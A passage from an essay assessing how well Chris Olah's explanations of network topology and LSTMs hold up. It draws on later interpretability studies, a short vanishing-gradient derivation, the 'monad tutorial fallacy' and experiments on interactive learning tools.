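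Olah proves that a network can't separate the disc from the ring around it if every layer has only two units, however many layers there are. A layer with two units turns each point into two numbers, so the data stays in a plane. If a tanh layer's multiplication by its weights is reversible, so is the whole layer, and it can only stretch and bend the plane. The ring still surrounds the disc afterwards, so no straight line can separate them. If the multiplication isn't reversible, it flattens the plane, and some of the disc's points land on top of the ring's. A third unit solves the problem because the network can then lift the disc out of the plane and pass a flat sheet between the classes.

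You can check a one-dimensional version by hand. A runs from -1/3 to 1/3, and B lies on both sides of it, from -1 to -2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so no single cut separates them. With two units, one that switches on above -1/2 and another above 1/2, a point at -0.8 becomes (0, 0), one at 0 becomes (1, 0), and one at 0.8 becomes (1, 1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0, 1 and 0, so a cut at 1/2 picks out A.

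The proof has limits that a reader could easily miss. It doesn't cover ReLU, a popular alternative to tanh that turns every negative number into 0, and Olah mentions this only in a parenthesis. He also doubts that real classes are often arranged this way, since pictures of cats probably don't completely surround pictures of dogs. And a network can do fairly well without fully separating the classes, as his own two-unit network did when it reached 80% accuracy on the disc and ring.

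In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) measured what happens to such shapes inside networks that classify almost perfectly. After each layer they counted the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in the data. A disc and a ring are each one piece, but only the ring has a loop. One of their data sets is much like Olah's example repeated nine times, with nine discs in the nine holes of a larger disc. The others consist of linked rings and nested shells. They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, and ran more than 10,000 of these counts.

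The shapes generally became simpler from layer to layer, fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The team then tried real data. For images of handwritten zeros, the total count fell from 525 to 1 by the sixth ReLU layer but was still 9 after ten tanh layers. The size of the fall depends on how close two points must be to count as connected. With a looser setting, the count for the same images starts at 6, and with the loosest it starts at 1. The ranking of ReLU above tanh is therefore better evidence than the drop from 525.

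In exact arithmetic, a reversible tanh layer can't change these counts. Naitzat and colleagues think it changes them in practice through rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it stores the tanh of any large enough number as exactly 1, and distinct points merge.

They write that Olah's post inspired their work, though they call it a Google Brain post when it appeared on his own site. They say the post did not reach their main conclusion, that networks work by changing the topology of their data. So the picture led to research, but a reader who took "stretches but never folds" as a description of all networks would be wrong about the ones that use ReLU.

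Olah himself was less enthusiastic. In May 2025 he joined a Hacker News discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his post. He wrote that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology, but after a decade "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He had had more success with the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, so that moving a list of numbers in a certain direction means more of some concept, and with circuits, which are networks of connected concepts. Another commenter pointed out that topology ignores size, which matters for telling a tabby cat from a tiger.

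This is a researcher's judgement about which ideas proved useful, and it is weak evidence of what readers learned from the post. But it supports the criticism, because the disc and ring example is as clear now as it was in 2014, and readers could not have told from its clarity that the author would end up relying on other ideas.

### What LSTM cells store

Olah only suggested, as an example, that an LSTM's memory might hold a subject's gender and later supply its grammatical number, but other researchers have since looked for something similar inside trained LSTMs.

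In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with 1,300 units, trained to predict words from Wikipedia. They gave it sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". Then they switched off one unit at a time. Only two units made a large difference across the harder sentences. Without one, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell from 92% to 48%, about the level of guessing. Without the other, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87% to 54%.

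The gates of these two units behave much as Olah's diagram suggests. The input gate lets in the subject's number and then largely closes, the forget gate stays near 1 while the network processes other words, and the output gate opens in time for the verb. The team also found a third unit that tracks whether the verb is still to come. Its connections push the forget gates of the two number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

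Olah's example is less accurate when the verb comes soon after the subject. In that case, many other units also track number, which they take from the last noun. The example leaves out this second, cruder system.

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) found that the same LSTM treats "he" as the default pronoun. The paper's method splits each prediction into the part that comes from particular words and the part that comes from constants built into the network. (Its diagram of the method is based on Olah's drawing of the LSTM.) The network did link pronouns to the right people. It rated "he" more likely than "she" in every sentence about two men, and in only 1.2% of sentences about two women. But the constants alone favoured "he" in every sentence, so the network favoured "she" only when the words in the sentence outweighed them. When the sentence mentioned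 two people in stereotypically female jobs, the network still rated "he" more likely 85% of the time.

In Olah's explanation, the network forgets one gender and stores another, handling both in the same way. He also suggests that the network stores gender in a particular place in memory, but Jumelet and colleagues didn't look for a single unit that does this. Their results support the general idea that an LSTM carries gender forward, but not the details of his explanation.

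A smaller experiment shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. In *Exploring LSTMs* (2017), Edwin Chen trained tiny LSTMs on strings of letters and coloured each unit by its activity. Some units did what he expected. One network learned to print as many b's as it had read a's, and one of its units acted as a counter. He trained another to copy three letters, so that "baaX" should be followed by "baa". One unit seemed to remember that the string had started with a "b". When Chen looked more closely, he found that the unit was active whenever the next letter would be a "b", anywhere in the string, so it was predicting the next letter rather than remembering the first.

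Together, these studies broadly support Olah's example, which was a good guess about grammatical number and a rough one about gender. But researchers needed experiments to find this out, and a reader in 2015 could not have known which part was more accurate.

### What a derivation adds

The LSTM post doesn't derive why corrections vanish in a plain recurrent network, but the derivation is short if the network's summary is a single number:

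$$h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + u x_t + b)$$

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = w\,(1 - h_t^2)$$

The second line gives the factor that multiplies a correction each time it moves back one step. If $w$ is 1 and the summary stays around 0.7, the factor is 1 - 0.49 = 0.51, and the correction soon vanishes. Raising $w$ to 1.96 brings the factor up to 1. But if the summary then stays close to 0 for twenty steps, the factor is 1.96 and the correction grows about 700,000-fold, so no fixed weight works for both cases.

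Along an LSTM's cell state, the factor is the forget gate, which the network can set to a new value at every step. (This leaves out corrections that travel through the gates themselves.) If the weights of an untrained LSTM start near zero, its forget gates start near $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and it loses corrections about as fast as the plain network. If the constant $b_f$ in the forget gate starts at 4 instead, the gate starts at 0.982 and about 70% of the correction survives twenty steps. A programmer whose LSTM won't learn could use this, but would have trouble getting it from the diagram or the conveyor belt comparison.

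Still, showing people more mathematics doesn't guarantee that they'll see the reasons for it. *CNN Explainer* (2020) presents an interactive tool that lets learners watch each calculation in an image-recognition network. One student who tried it said of the layers, "I know how to compute them", but didn't know why anyone would compute them. Another understood max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch, but couldn't see why throwing information away should help.

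Chen's tutorial presents each gate as the answer to a need, using the example of a program that labels scenes in a film. The program should forget the location when a scene ends, but remember that a character has died. Chen renames the forget gate "remember", since a value of 1 means keep. This approach explains the purpose of each part better than a list of equations would, though Chen doesn't derive the vanishing correction either.

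Olah's choice seems reasonable for a first explanation. The derivation needs calculus and makes more sense to someone who already knows what the forget gate is for.

### The monad tutorial fallacy

Programmers had a similar argument about monads years before Olah's post. A monad is a pattern for chaining the steps of a program together, common in the language Haskell and notoriously hard to learn. In January 2009 Brent Yorgey described what he called the "monad tutorial fallacy", and he returned to it in *Monads are not like burritos* (2025). He invented a programmer named Joe, who struggles with monads until he finally understands them and decides that they are like burritos. Joe then writes a tutorial explaining monads as burritos, which helps nobody. He thinks the analogy gave him his understanding, but it came from working through the details, which his readers haven't done.

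Yorgey thinks analogies help when they come with concrete examples and active effort from the learner. By that standard, the LSTM post does quite well on examples, since it has the sentence about France, the pronouns and the equations. But it has no exercises to try or predictions to make, so readers can reach the end without finding out what they have missed.

In the December 2025 Hacker News thread about *The Illustrated Transformer*, the commenter who complained about the number of transformer tutorials made the same comparison, saying that it reminded them of monads. Others disagreed, including one who often finds the standard explanation hard to follow and is glad to have "options 2 through 10". Another commenter had watched Sanderson's videos but still couldn't grasp queries and keys. The advice they got included programming a transformer from scratch, and one person had only understood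 the subject after asking the AI model Claude question after question. Both suggestions require the learner to do something, which is Yorgey's point.

Olah would probably say that this misses what he was trying to do. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to spare readers' working memory without watering down the idea. Struggling with bad notation doesn't teach readers about LSTMs, so removing that struggle should only help them. Yorgey is defending the effort readers put into the idea itself. The two views conflict only if smoother explanations also reduce that effort, and some experiments bear on whether they do.

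### Experiments with learners

The most relevant experiment is about LSTMs. Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) built exploRNN, an interactive, animated tool for learning about recurrent networks, and tested it on 37 students from a deep learning course. Some used the tool, and the others read the same information as text with figures and formulas. Both groups then answered 11 open questions.

| Measure | Text | Interactive tool |
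|---|---|---|
| Recalling terms and facts | 80% | 63% |
| Explaining the material | 65% | 66% |
| Applying it to new cases | 58% | 68% |
| How much they liked it (out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The students who used the tool liked it more and found the material easier, but they didn't clearly learn more. In their abstract, Bäuerle and colleagues call the tool "particularly helpful for deeper understanding". The results don't support this, because the differences in explaining and applying were well within what chance could produce. Students who read the text did better on recall, but that result is uncertain too. The reported p-value is 0.028, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two formats worked equally well. That figure appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided version gives about 0.056, just outside the conventional limit of 0.05.

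They suggest that the tool may have made students feel they knew enough too soon. Yorgey's argument would predict this danger, but the study didn't measure it directly. The text also had pictures, so the experiment compared two illustrated formats and can't show whether intuition should come before derivation.

A larger study had a better result for interaction. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer*, a web page that runs a small language model so that learners can type their own text and watch the next-word probabilities change. They randomly assigned 90 people who knew little about AI to the tool, an edited version of Alammar's illustrated post on GPT-2, or edited videos by 3Blue1Brown. Each person studied for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The tool's users got 73.3% right, significantly more than either of the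 other groups.

Members of the video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One gave a rating of 4 out of 5 and then admitted to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues call this a possible "illusory understanding", in which a smooth story makes people feel that they have learned more than they can recall. This is also a reason to be careful about treating praise as evidence of understanding, because readers who say that an explanation made everything clear may be reporting only that feeling.

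The study has weaknesses. The team tested its own tool, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning goals and review the quiz were also co-authors. The quiz came straight after the lesson and left out the mathematics, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later or whether they could use the formulas. But the tool's users did comparatively poorly on the one topic that had no interactive part, which suggests that interaction itself helped.

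The evidence for CNN Explainer is much weaker. Its developers watched 16 students use it for about 50 minutes each and asked them to rate it. The average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on everything except how easy it was to understand, but nobody tested what the students had learned. The students loved the animations, but one said that convolution, the network's central operation, was "not easy to understand" from animation alone.

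None of these three studies tested Olah's posts. Cho and colleagues trace the rise of interactive articles about deep learning to his 2014 essays, but they gave learners a post by Alammar. Bäuerle and colleagues came closer, because they had to decide how to draw a recurrent network. Olah unrolls the network's loop into a row of identical copies, but learners in Bäuerle's early trials had trouble telling such copies from separate stacked layers, so the team kept the loop and animated it. The team gives no figures for those trials, and Olah's post may prevent the confusion by showing the loop first and explaining the unrolling.
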